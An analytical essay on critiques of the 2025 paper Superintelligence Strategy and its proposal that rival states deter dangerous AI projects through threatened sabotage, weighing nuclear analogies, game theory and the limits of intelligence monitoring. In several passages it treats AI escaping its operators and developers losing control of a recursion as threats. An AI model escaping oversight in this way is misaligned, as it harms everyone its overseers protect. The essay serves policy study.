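# Critiques of Superintelligence Strategy and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

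## What Superintelligence Strategy proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a policy paper on how rival states might avoid a war or a catastrophic accident while superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is being developed. At the time, Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. The paper recommends deterrence between great powers, controls to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and investment in national competitiveness. Most of the attention has gone to the deterrence part, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which any state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the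 attempt.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which a first strike would bring a devastating strike in return. Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what the other side expects to come of it. A state can threaten harm beyond the failure of the act (deterrence by punishment) or make the act likely to fail (deterrence by denial). MAD relies purely on punishment. Retaliation would save nobody, but the prospect of it makes a first strike suicidal. MAIM relies mostly on denial, because a government that expects to lose its datacenters before they produce anything has little reason to spend heavily on them. *Superintelligence Strategy* also leaves room for threats against assets unrelated to AI, which would be deterrence by punishment.

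### Why a rival's project would look intolerable

Hendrycks and colleagues start from a standard premise of international relations that no authority stands above states, so each one watches its power relative to the others. Superintelligence would upset the balance of power because it would speed up all military invention at once. Some of the resulting weapons might let a state coerce its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, and others might give it a strategic monopoly, meaning enough power to impose its will even on nuclear-armed rivals. A strategic monopoly would require something like a reliable way of finding missile submarines and mobile launchers, or a missile defence that works. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which announced the paper, Hendrycks (2025) conceded that undermining mutual assured destruction (MAD) is "a high bar", but thought a state with superintelligence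 could clear it in several ways.

Suppose a rival is close to building such a system. If the rival keeps control of it, everyone else is at the rival's mercy, and if the rival loses control, the AI endangers everyone, including the rival. Survival is at stake either way, so a government can decide that the project must not finish without first judging whether the rival's engineers are competent, though it does have to believe that superintelligence is possible and near.

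*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that large AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and disrupt, because they depend on enormous datacenters that satellites can see, staff from many countries, and networks that a capable intelligence service can penetrate. It argues that burying the datacenters would not fix this, since construction would take three to five times as long, total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere during construction. States therefore have both a motive to disrupt a bid for dominance and the ability to do it. A state that knows this in advance gains little by starting one, and the same holds for its rivals, so they deter each other without first negotiating a treaty.

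*Superintelligence Strategy* cites as precedents the United States' serious consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and a proposal by Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. These cases show that preventive attacks are tempting, but they are weaker evidence that states carry them out, since neither attack took place.

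*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", its term for fully autonomous AI research and development, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation, as opposed to research in which AI merely assists people. The paper gives the example of a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. On paper, 10,000 copies of it would supply the labour of a million researchers. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into one year, so the argument does not depend on the million figure.

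A recursion could create both dangers at once by turning a modest lead into an unassailable one and by outpacing its builders' safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone runs a recursion at full speed with existing techniques. They also doubt that competing governments would be careful. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials who fear losing an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk.

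### The ladder, and how to keep it steady

The authors call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack, and they arrange the possibilities in an escalation ladder, a set of responses in order of severity:

1. Espionage against AI developers and their facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, which degrades a project without announcing itself. The authors put the theft of a model on this rung too.
3. Overt cyberattacks on datacenters or the power plants that feed them.
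4. Kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes, on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI.

Superintelligence Strategy describes the fourth rung as probably unnecessary. It also recommends that governments expand their capacity for cyberattack, partly so that nobody feels driven to use missiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to need upkeep, as MAD did. Superintelligence Strategy proposes that each side make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. This includes agreeing on what are usually called red lines, the acts that a state says or implies will trigger its response. The paper also recommends that governments place large datacenters far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, and that they refrain from hardening datacenters against attack.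 The second recommendation is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike. A fortified datacenter would have a similar effect, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that even rumours of one could cause alarm.

Superintelligence Strategy also proposes transparency about datacenters. Most datacenters run ordinary consumer services, and a rival that cannot tell these from a bid for dominance may attack the wrong target or attack everything. The threat of maiming gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spies alone. Because human inspectors would learn trade and military secrets, the paper suggests using an AI system that would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility complies with its declared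 limits. The paper describes AI inspection as speculative but increasingly plausible. It also mentions a joint off-switch, without developing the idea.

Under the proposal, each great power would have to leave perhaps its most valuable industrial asset open to attack and inspection by its main adversary, and trust that the adversary will do the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. While it holds, they expect AI below the dangerous threshold to spread through the economy and make states richer, which would give leaders more to lose from conflict and allow a period of détente. States could then begin a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits, reaching superintelligence together. Superintelligence Strategy gives this final stage little more than a paragraph. It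 does not say who would supervise, what share each country would get, or why growing wealth should produce détente rather than a better-funded rivalry.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence works on states because they have something to lose, but terrorists are much harder to deter, so the second part of the strategy aims to restrict what they can obtain. Superintelligence Strategy proposes treating advanced AI chips roughly as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences and would record every transfer, and officials would inspect datacenters in person. The chips could also report their location and shut down if someone moved them across a forbidden border. Chips are suited to these controls because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, whereas people who know an algorithm can take that knowledge abroad.

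Controls on chips do not help once a dangerous model has been stolen or released. Superintelligence Strategy therefore recommends that developers protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI, and that the public release of weights be forbidden for any model with the skills of an expert virologist. For models available only through a company's interface, it recommends training them to refuse dangerous requests, filters, identity checks for customers who need sensitive capabilities, and mandatory government testing. It asks for enough security to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal insiders, but not a superpower. Security against a superpower could take years and would drive out foreign researchers. It would also make a project harder for rivals to watch and disrupt, and MAIM depends on their being able to do both.

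The third part, competitiveness, is the most conventional. The United States and its allies depend on Taiwan for high-end AI chips, and a Chinese invasion would cut off the supply, so *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for subsidised chip factories at home. It also calls for secure supplies of drones and the careful adoption of AI in military command, with explicit human approval for the more escalatory attacks. AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, would have legal duties close to those of a human professional: to take reasonable care, not to lie, and to be loyal to the person they serve. Each agent would carry an identifier that ties it to an accountable person or company. The proposals on nonproliferation and competitiveness met little resistance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reject much of the case for MAIM but consider many of the paper's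 other proposals worth adopting, especially these. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, largely welcomed them too.

### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues present their plan as the alternative to three others. The first would lift all restrictions on AI developers, chip exports and the release of model weights. Its supporters argue that AI favours defenders, so wide access makes everyone safer. Superintelligence Strategy argues that attackers have the advantage in biology and infrastructure, because a virus spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and power grids and water systems run on software that may go unpatched for years.

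Superintelligence Strategy is also critical of a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers would halt development immediately or once tests revealed some hazardous capability. It argues that armed forces want those same capabilities, and that a treaty without verification (agreed measures, such as inspections, by which states check one another's AI projects) would leave each side suspecting the other of secret work. The objection also applies to the paper's own end point, a jointly supervised recursion, which would need verification at least as good. The paper answers that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to comply that a treaty alone does not, because a state that turns inspectors away puts its datacenters at risk.

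Finally, *Superintelligence Strategy* argues against a government AI project that seeks a monopoly. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The paper describes such a project as a compound in the American desert, housing the country's best researchers and chips, that rivals could watch by satellite and attack. It argues that China would not wait passively for the United States to dictate terms or cause an accident.

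The strength of this argument depends on MAIM. If China would not sabotage the desert compound, the case against building it would rest mainly on the danger of losing control of the AI and the hostility the attempt would provoke. So it matters a good deal whether *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts sabotage or recommends that states threaten it.

### Prediction or recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* both describes MAIM and recommends it, often on the same page. The chapter on deterrence calls MAIM the default regime and says superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". It then advises governments to build up cyberattack capabilities, and an appendix proposes measuring progress by the number of critical, still-unknown software flaws that a state could use to disable a major project. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed by the same authors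 that TIME published the week of the launch, predicts that MAIM will become the default and also says the United States "must make clear" that destabilizing projects will provoke retaliation. The Center for AI Safety's campaign site calls on policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

Readers have interpreted MAIM in different ways. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads it as a forecast of what great powers will do. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, treats it as a proposed regime in which a state would limit its own AI development and threaten sabotage to make rivals do the same. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, treats it as both a diagnosis and a prescription. Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether MAIM was meant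 as a prediction or a proposal, and chose to test the prediction. A moderator of the forum where Hendrycks announced the paper complained that, like a self-fulfilling prophecy, it presents what its authors want as inevitable.

A defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, granted that the point "could have been clearer" and separated the description from the recommendation. The description is that states can already cripple one another's large AI projects and have reason to do so when a rival pulls far ahead. The recommendation is that they should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, says much the same, that states will probably feel the impulse to sabotage and that the right measures can turn that impulse into stable deterrence. This is clearer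 than the original, but the recommendation still depends on the prediction, because keeping datacenters vulnerable deters nobody unless rivals are credibly willing to attack them.

Hendrycks and colleagues posted the paper to a public archive on 7 March 2025 and also changed the wording of its summary when they revised it on 14 April. In the March summary, states that fear for their survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the April summary, the same states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The revision replaced sabotage with the threat of sabotage and narrowed the targets from competing projects to destabilizing ones.

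This is easy to overstate, because the TIME op-ed, published in the launch week, already spoke of threatening sabotage, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which introduced the paper to subscribers, said rivals would "threaten or employ" it. The April revision also keeps much of the stronger language. Its abstract still describes a regime in which a bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals", and its chapter on deterrence says states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". In the appendix to the April text, *Superintelligence Strategy* denies advocating attacking or bombing other countries' AI facilities and compares itself to Cold War analysis of MAD, which was not a call for nuclear war. The appendix describes MAIM as a dynamic that "may soon exist between major powers", whereas the abstract says it "already describes the strategic picture".

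## Whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a new example of a kind of stability that nuclear strategists already know. In a diagram, they set MAD beside MAIM and label both "Stable". According to the caption, MAIM would not replace MAD, so great powers would be vulnerable in both ways at once.

The comparison is weakest where Superintelligence Strategy uses the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a model for leaving datacenters unfortified. Under the treaty, cities stayed exposed while missile submarines stayed hidden, and the standoff depended on both. A government whose weapons could survive a first strike did not need to rush to fire them. In MAIM, the exposed asset is the datacenter, which is also the source of the power that rivals fear. Its nearest nuclear equivalent is a missile that the enemy can destroy in its silo. Cold War strategists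 worried about such missiles because they tempted both sides to act early.

Nuclear deterrence became more stable as weapons became harder to hit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over racing, expects the opposite for MAIM. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be "dangerously unstable".

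### Seven features of nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that, they argue, make devastating nuclear retaliation so likely that nobody strikes first. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of these features and may lack the other three.

| Feature | In nuclear deterrence | In MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Missing: AI advances in small steps, none of which stands out |
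| Visible attack | The victim sees missiles coming in time to react | Missing: a state could hide its project, or rivals could misjudge an open one |
| Clear attribution | The victim knows who fired | Missing: AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods |
| Surviving ability to retaliate | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Unclear: nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable |
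| Reliable retaliation | The enemy cannot intercept the reply | Unclear: sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild |
| Weapons that stay under control | Warheads do nothing by themselves | Unclear: advanced AI might escape its operators |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all of the above | Missing: governments do not yet operate by MAIM |

The defender of the paper who commented under the article objected that the points on attribution and on surviving a first strike apply to AIs attacking countries, whereas MAIM is about countries attacking AI projects. A missile strike on a datacenter would be easy to attribute, and a state that loses its AI project can still sabotage someone else's. Both objections seem right. The point about control is ambiguous, because an AI that might escape makes the world less safe but also gives rivals a stronger reason to stop the project, which is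 part of the case for MAIM.

The same defender conceded in the comment that MAIM is less stable than MAD, because rivals have a limited view of each other's projects and sabotage might not work. The defender described both as problems for later, since for now security at AI companies is poor and there are few large datacenters. This concession is hard to reconcile with a diagram that gives MAIM and MAD the same label.

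### A game with an infinite prize

MAD rests on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Another objection, from game theory, is that MAIM has no such equilibrium. In this argument's model, each state can develop AI moderately, race for superintelligence, or attack the other's project. The winner of a race receives an infinite payoff, and the loser receives anything from catastrophe to a share in the abundance. Racing is then better than moderation whatever the other side does. Sabotage only delays a project, so the penalty is too mild to outweigh the prize.

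This result depends almost entirely on treating the prize as infinite. MAIM works by lowering the odds that a race succeeds, but any nonzero chance of an infinite prize, even one in a billion, would justify racing. For a finite prize, let V be the value of winning, c the cost of the attempt, m the value of mutual moderation, and p the probability that a project survives sabotage. If failure brings no loss beyond c, racing is worthwhile only when pV − c exceeds m, so p must exceed (m + c)/V. With invented values of 100 for V, 30 for m and 10 for c, a state should race only if it thinks its project has more than a 40% chance of surviving sabotage. Mutual restraint can therefore be an equilibrium if sabotage is reliable enough for the size of the prize, and if neither side gains by attacking a project that is already moderate.

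The objection also counts only the good outcome in the racer's payoff, though it allows that superintelligence might kill everyone. Tan (2025) shows in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that including this danger need not favour restraint. In Tan's model, two rivals choose when to deploy a powerful AI. The first to succeed takes nearly everything, and a failed deployment ruins both. A player who waits is still exposed to the other's failure, so the expected loss from catastrophe enters the payoffs for both leading and following, and cancels out when a player compares them. A bigger potential catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

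Cooperation is easier to sustain in other models. In one that Tan cites, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, it is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since their players are deciding whether to start a race and Tan's are already in one.

Tan's players can wait or deploy, but they cannot sabotage each other. MAIM adds that option, and a state that can stop its rival's project no longer has to choose between racing and waiting for ruin. If sabotage works, Tan's result is as much a reason to want something like MAIM as to doubt it. The three-way game leaves out a harder case for MAIM, in which a state sabotages its rival and keeps racing. The main deterrent is the prospect that the rival will do the same.

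### Preemption instead of retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that critics were holding MAIM to the wrong standard. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say that the argument for MAIM rests on features of AI itself. A state retaliates after an attack under MAD, whereas under MAIM it disrupts a project that looks like an imminent threat, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM would then not require an ability to retaliate, nor would it require attribution, since the risk of sabotage makes a project a poor investment whoever the saboteur is.

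MAIM's proponents also point out that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions, such as rational leaders and a secure second strike, have come under strain. They expect less of MAIM, which only has to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

The emphasis on preemption was already present in March, when the authors' TIME op-ed described "preemptive sabotage" in the same passage as "a parallel deterrence dynamic". But the paper is not consistent about it, and the conclusion of the revised version still refers to "a retaliatory response".

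The reply answers the points about attribution and surviving retaliation if the only aim is to make a project fail. But attribution matters when sabotage is also meant to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal rising discomfort through escalating interference, and an anonymous malfunction is a poor signal because the engineers may take it for a bug. The reply also doesn't resolve doubts about whether sabotage is reliable. A threat of nuclear punishment can deter even if it is unlikely to be carried out, because the harm would be so great, whereas a threat to make a project fail deters only to the extent that the sabotage is likely to work.

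Without retaliation, MAIM also loses part of what made MAD stable. In a nuclear crisis, each side can wait because striking first gains it nothing. Preemption rewards whoever acts early, so a government that cannot tell how close its rival is to superintelligence has reason to attack too soon. Retaliation is also the main restraint on a state that would like to sabotage its rival and continue its own AI development. The paper's conclusion may mention retaliation only as a leftover from the nuclear parallel, but MAIM needs it.

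Iran is also a weak example of deterrence. It went on enriching uranium after the Stuxnet malware damaged its centrifuges, and American bombers struck its facilities in June 2025 after threats and sanctions had failed to end the programme. Iran also had no nuclear weapons and no comparable way to sabotage an American project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which says a regime of mutual sabotage threats may arise by default, also cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's as precedents. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. These cases all show that states will sabotage a project they fear, but none shows two nuclear powers restraining each other by threatening sabotage.

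MAD is still the main precedent for MAIM, so the comparison has to serve as evidence and not only as illustration. MAD's survival is evidence that deterrence can work in imperfect conditions. But it survived with warheads on submarines that nobody could reliably find, and MAIM has no equivalent reserve. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* takes a reasonable middle position, recommending that AI strategists use Cold War ideas selectively. The first limit it gives is that rivals may not be able to observe the threshold before superintelligence.

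### Whether a lead in AI means subjugation

The effects of a nuclear bomb are known, while MAIM relies on a prediction that a state which falls far enough behind in AI will be at the leader's mercy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. The claim that leading in AI would let a state dominate other countries therefore needs its own argument.

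Wildeford and Delaney doubt that step for three reasons. Progress may stay gradual enough that no country gets far ahead, and in 2025 they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. A country that fell behind could steal the leader's model. And states could probably harden their nuclear forces enough to keep a credible second strike.

On the first point, the defender in the comments saw no disagreement with the paper. The gap between a state and its rival is what endangers the state, and if everyone were confident that the gap would stay small, there would be less reason to sabotage a rival's AI project. A recursion could widen the gap in capability even if the lead in months stayed the same. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same argument and note that most leading AI companies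 are planning for a recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In their view, states cannot stake their security on the companies being wrong.

The companies' plans are good evidence that someone will attempt a recursion, but weaker evidence that it would put its developer far ahead of everyone else. Still, even a modest chance of subjugation could justify sabotage by a government if the sabotage took few resources and was safe.

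The defender replied that stealing a model is itself a kind of maiming, since it narrows the gap. That fits the escalation ladder, but it weakens the case for deterrence. If theft reliably restored the balance, a lagging state would have a milder remedy than sabotage. Theft would also leave two states holding the dangerous model, which would not reduce the risk of losing control.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, contains the fullest case that nuclear forces would survive. The collection comes from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In its fourth chapter, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence only by enabling a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

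A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could also add decoys, or move submarines into lakes where enemy forces cannot follow. Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder, because a state whose missiles were blocked could smuggle warheads in. Russia's development of Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

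The weaker side keeps its bargaining power if nuclear forces survive. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the side with the better army. For example, the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, even though North Korea has a tiny economy.

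Hendrycks and Khoja place less weight on any single superweapon than on how quickly the leader could develop and field new ones. The disagreement is largely about how long an idea takes to become a working weapon. Fearon expects factories, training and military organisation to slow the leader down and give rivals time to respond. This argument is persuasive for AI that resembles a very good research staff. Fearon also applies it to superintelligence, which is MAIM's concern, but it is less persuasive there because a superintelligence might speed up manufacturing too.

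Even if Fearon is right, some of the motive for MAIM remains. Fearon grants that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, and that a partial improvement in first-strike capability could set off a dangerous arms race. He offers no considered view in the chapter on AIs that are themselves a threat to security, so his argument doesn't address the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI.

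### Whether governments believe it

Whether a state attempts sabotage will depend on what its leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. According to the editors' introduction to the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Conversely, leaders who dismiss a real danger will not act on it. MAIM also requires each government to believe that its rivals are convinced of the danger, or it will take their threats for bluffs.

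*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States might lower the risk of preventive war by making adversaries more confident that it would not use its advantage in AI to trample them. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such promises would work, and say American assurances of peaceful intent would not reassure Russia.

Wildeford and Delaney think governments would need to be very confident of the danger before risking war over it, especially while AI training, unlike bombing datacenters, is considered normal business. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change with strategic conditions, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But MAD became thinkable after Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons do, whereas MAIM requires leaders to act before anyone has built a superintelligence. Lesser demonstrations, such as an AI that does research unaided, might persuade them in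 time.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that many analysts in the American security establishment know these arguments, and that Chinese analysts are presumably just as alert. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. This is plausible, but they name no officials, and routine preparation does not show that a president would order an attack. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024 evidently believed that advanced AI would bring a great advantage, and it concluded that the United States should race to build it.

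The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. China's internet regulator also warned about advanced models escaping the closed environments in which developers test them. These officials regard AI as a security problem, and the regulator's warning is close to the fear of lost control that MAIM relies on. But in these statements, as Gunitsky describes them, neither the minister nor the regulator mentioned an American monopoly on power or threatened to stop an American project.

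## Whether rivals could see a dangerous project in time

A government that fears a rival's AI has to work out which of the rival's projects is dangerous and how close it is to completion. MAIM requires more from intelligence services than MAD did, because a state has to act before any harm has occurred. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, finds the framework compelling but thinks the United States and China are both likely to fail at this task.

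### Four obstacles to watching a rival

Chips, computing power and datacenters are the easiest things to count, but Arnold doubts that they measure progress well. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and none of these is visible in satellite photographs. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. It cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, and it surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

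Hendrycks and colleagues call compute "the most robust tracker of AI capabilities" and cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its benchmark scores. Even with a correlation that high across many models, two leading projects with similar numbers of chips can differ widely in capability, and a rival most needs to distinguish between projects like these.

Progress may also come in bursts. Arnold worries that a lab could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before foreign analysts understand what is happening. Each government would know this could happen in the other's country, which adds to the temptation to strike early.

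Rivals would also have to watch many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. China can probably penetrate these labs more easily than the United States can penetrate Chinese ones, because American companies have lax security and China's closed political system puts fewer limits on its counterintelligence, though Chinese companies do publish many of their models. A dozen labs does not seem like many for a superpower's intelligence service to watch, so the imbalance is probably the more serious problem. If only one state can see its rival's projects, the rival is deterred but the state itself is not.

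A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often copy the rival's work too. The victim of an intrusion cannot easily tell monitoring from theft, and a state that expects theft will tighten its security, which also hinders rivals who only want to monitor it. Arnold also expects states to spread disinformation that understates their progress, since a state that appears to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged.

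### False alarms and missed alarms

These obstacles can cause false alarms or lead analysts to miss real dangers, and Arnold gives an example of each. In the first, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. In the second, they overlook a powerful new model design until it is too late.

Even fairly good monitoring would raise mostly false alarms if real recursions were rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state suspects 1,000 projects and 5% of them are real recursions. Its monitoring flags 90% of the real ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

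| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recursions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless projects | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 alarms, 95, or about two in three, are false. Catching all 50 real recursions would barely change that proportion, but flagging only 1% of harmless projects would cut it to fewer than one in five. The state therefore most needs a way to clear innocent projects. Inspections do this better than spying because the owner of a harmless datacenter has a reason to cooperate.

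Whether a government should attack on a one-in-three chance of being right depends on the relative size of two harms. Let L be the loss from ignoring a real recursion and C the harm from sabotaging a harmless project, including any retaliation. If sabotage reliably works, and does little harm of its own when the target is real, attacking a flagged project is worthwhile when 45 × L exceeds 95 × C, or when L is more than about twice C. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that survival is at stake, which would put L far above that. A government that accepted their argument might therefore attack while knowing that most of its alarms were false, so the fear that makes the threat of sabotage credible also makes mistaken attacks more likely.

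### What a red line needs

*Refining MAIM*, the April 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Four concern the strength of the threat and how the other side weighs it. The other three require a red line that anyone taking the unwanted action must cross, that rivals can monitor, and that states can communicate clearly.

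*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterring "destabilizing" projects but does not define the term precisely. In a social media post after publication, Hendrycks gave an intelligence recursion as an example of a red line. He said one would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

MIRI considers this line as late as a line could be. MAIM would permit a company to have thousands of AIs writing software on their own. Switching them to AI research might require no new buildings or chips, so a rival would have little to detect and little time to respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, states that rivals must detect a violation and respond within the "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond what is permitted. Once AIs can automate research, that time may be very short even for a country with limited computing power.

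A state might also approach the line through what strategists call salami slicing, a series of steps each too small to justify a response. In AI this can happen without a deliberate plan, because every new model speeds up its developer's researchers a little more than the last.

Drawing the line earlier, at models that could automate research, creates other problems. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so the line would include ordinary commercial models. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government relying on espionage would know less than the developers.

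MIRI's most pointed objection is that MAIM is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot threaten to sabotage a recursion it cannot detect. If detection requires inspections, the state needs inspections before it can make the threat meant to secure them. According to MIRI, states could avoid this problem only by threatening something they can already identify, such as ordinary datacenters or assets unrelated to AI. The target would have good reason to resist this as blackmail.

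MIRI's alternative is a much earlier red line, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

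By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed limit, so the model that surprised analysts who were counting chips would have crossed this line. Violations are easier to detect because the limit covers much more AI development, but it would also halt frontier development, whereas MAIM is meant to let countries keep growing richer from AI below the dangerous threshold. Scher and colleagues accept this tradeoff and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also expect better algorithms to make models trained within the limit steadily more capable, so they would restrict some AI research as well. Research is harder to monitor than chips, so part of the problem that drawing the line earlier was supposed to solve would return.

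### How far the replies go

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line because it would clearly warrant disruption. This answers the complaint that there is no red line, but it does not show that anyone could detect a recursion under way.

They say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving plenty of time to disrupt it. They name no projections, but MIRI's own researchers have come close to agreeing. Scher and colleagues suggest that AIs doing AI research could produce substantially superhuman AI "in months or a few years". So the objection that a recursion would be too fast looks weaker than it did in April 2025. But a rival can use only the time left after it notices the recursion. Six months is long enough to disrupt a known project, but may not be long enough to discover one, convince a president and then disrupt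 it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" likewise constrain people.

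The power grid example is a good answer to anyone who thinks deterrence needs exact thresholds, but a poor one to Arnold, because everyone would notice a national blackout. With the grid, rivals are unsure how severe an attack would trigger a response, whereas with AI they may also be unsure whether the forbidden act has happened. A court can settle what "reasonable" means after hearing both sides, but rival governments have no such court. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not work, and they want continuing talks to make the lines clearer.

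They say that if talks fail, the early steps on the escalation ladder can warn a state that it has gone too far. This could work against a state that is running a recursion and knows it. A state that has done nothing forbidden would learn only that its rival is willing to attack, and might conclude that restraint offers no protection. In the example above, two in three warnings would go to states that had done nothing forbidden.

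Their broadest reply to Arnold is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, and they grant that both could drive states to escalate early or by mistake. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also claims that the threat of sabotage stabilises relations without lengthy treaty negotiations, which is hard to defend if stability has to wait for inspections.

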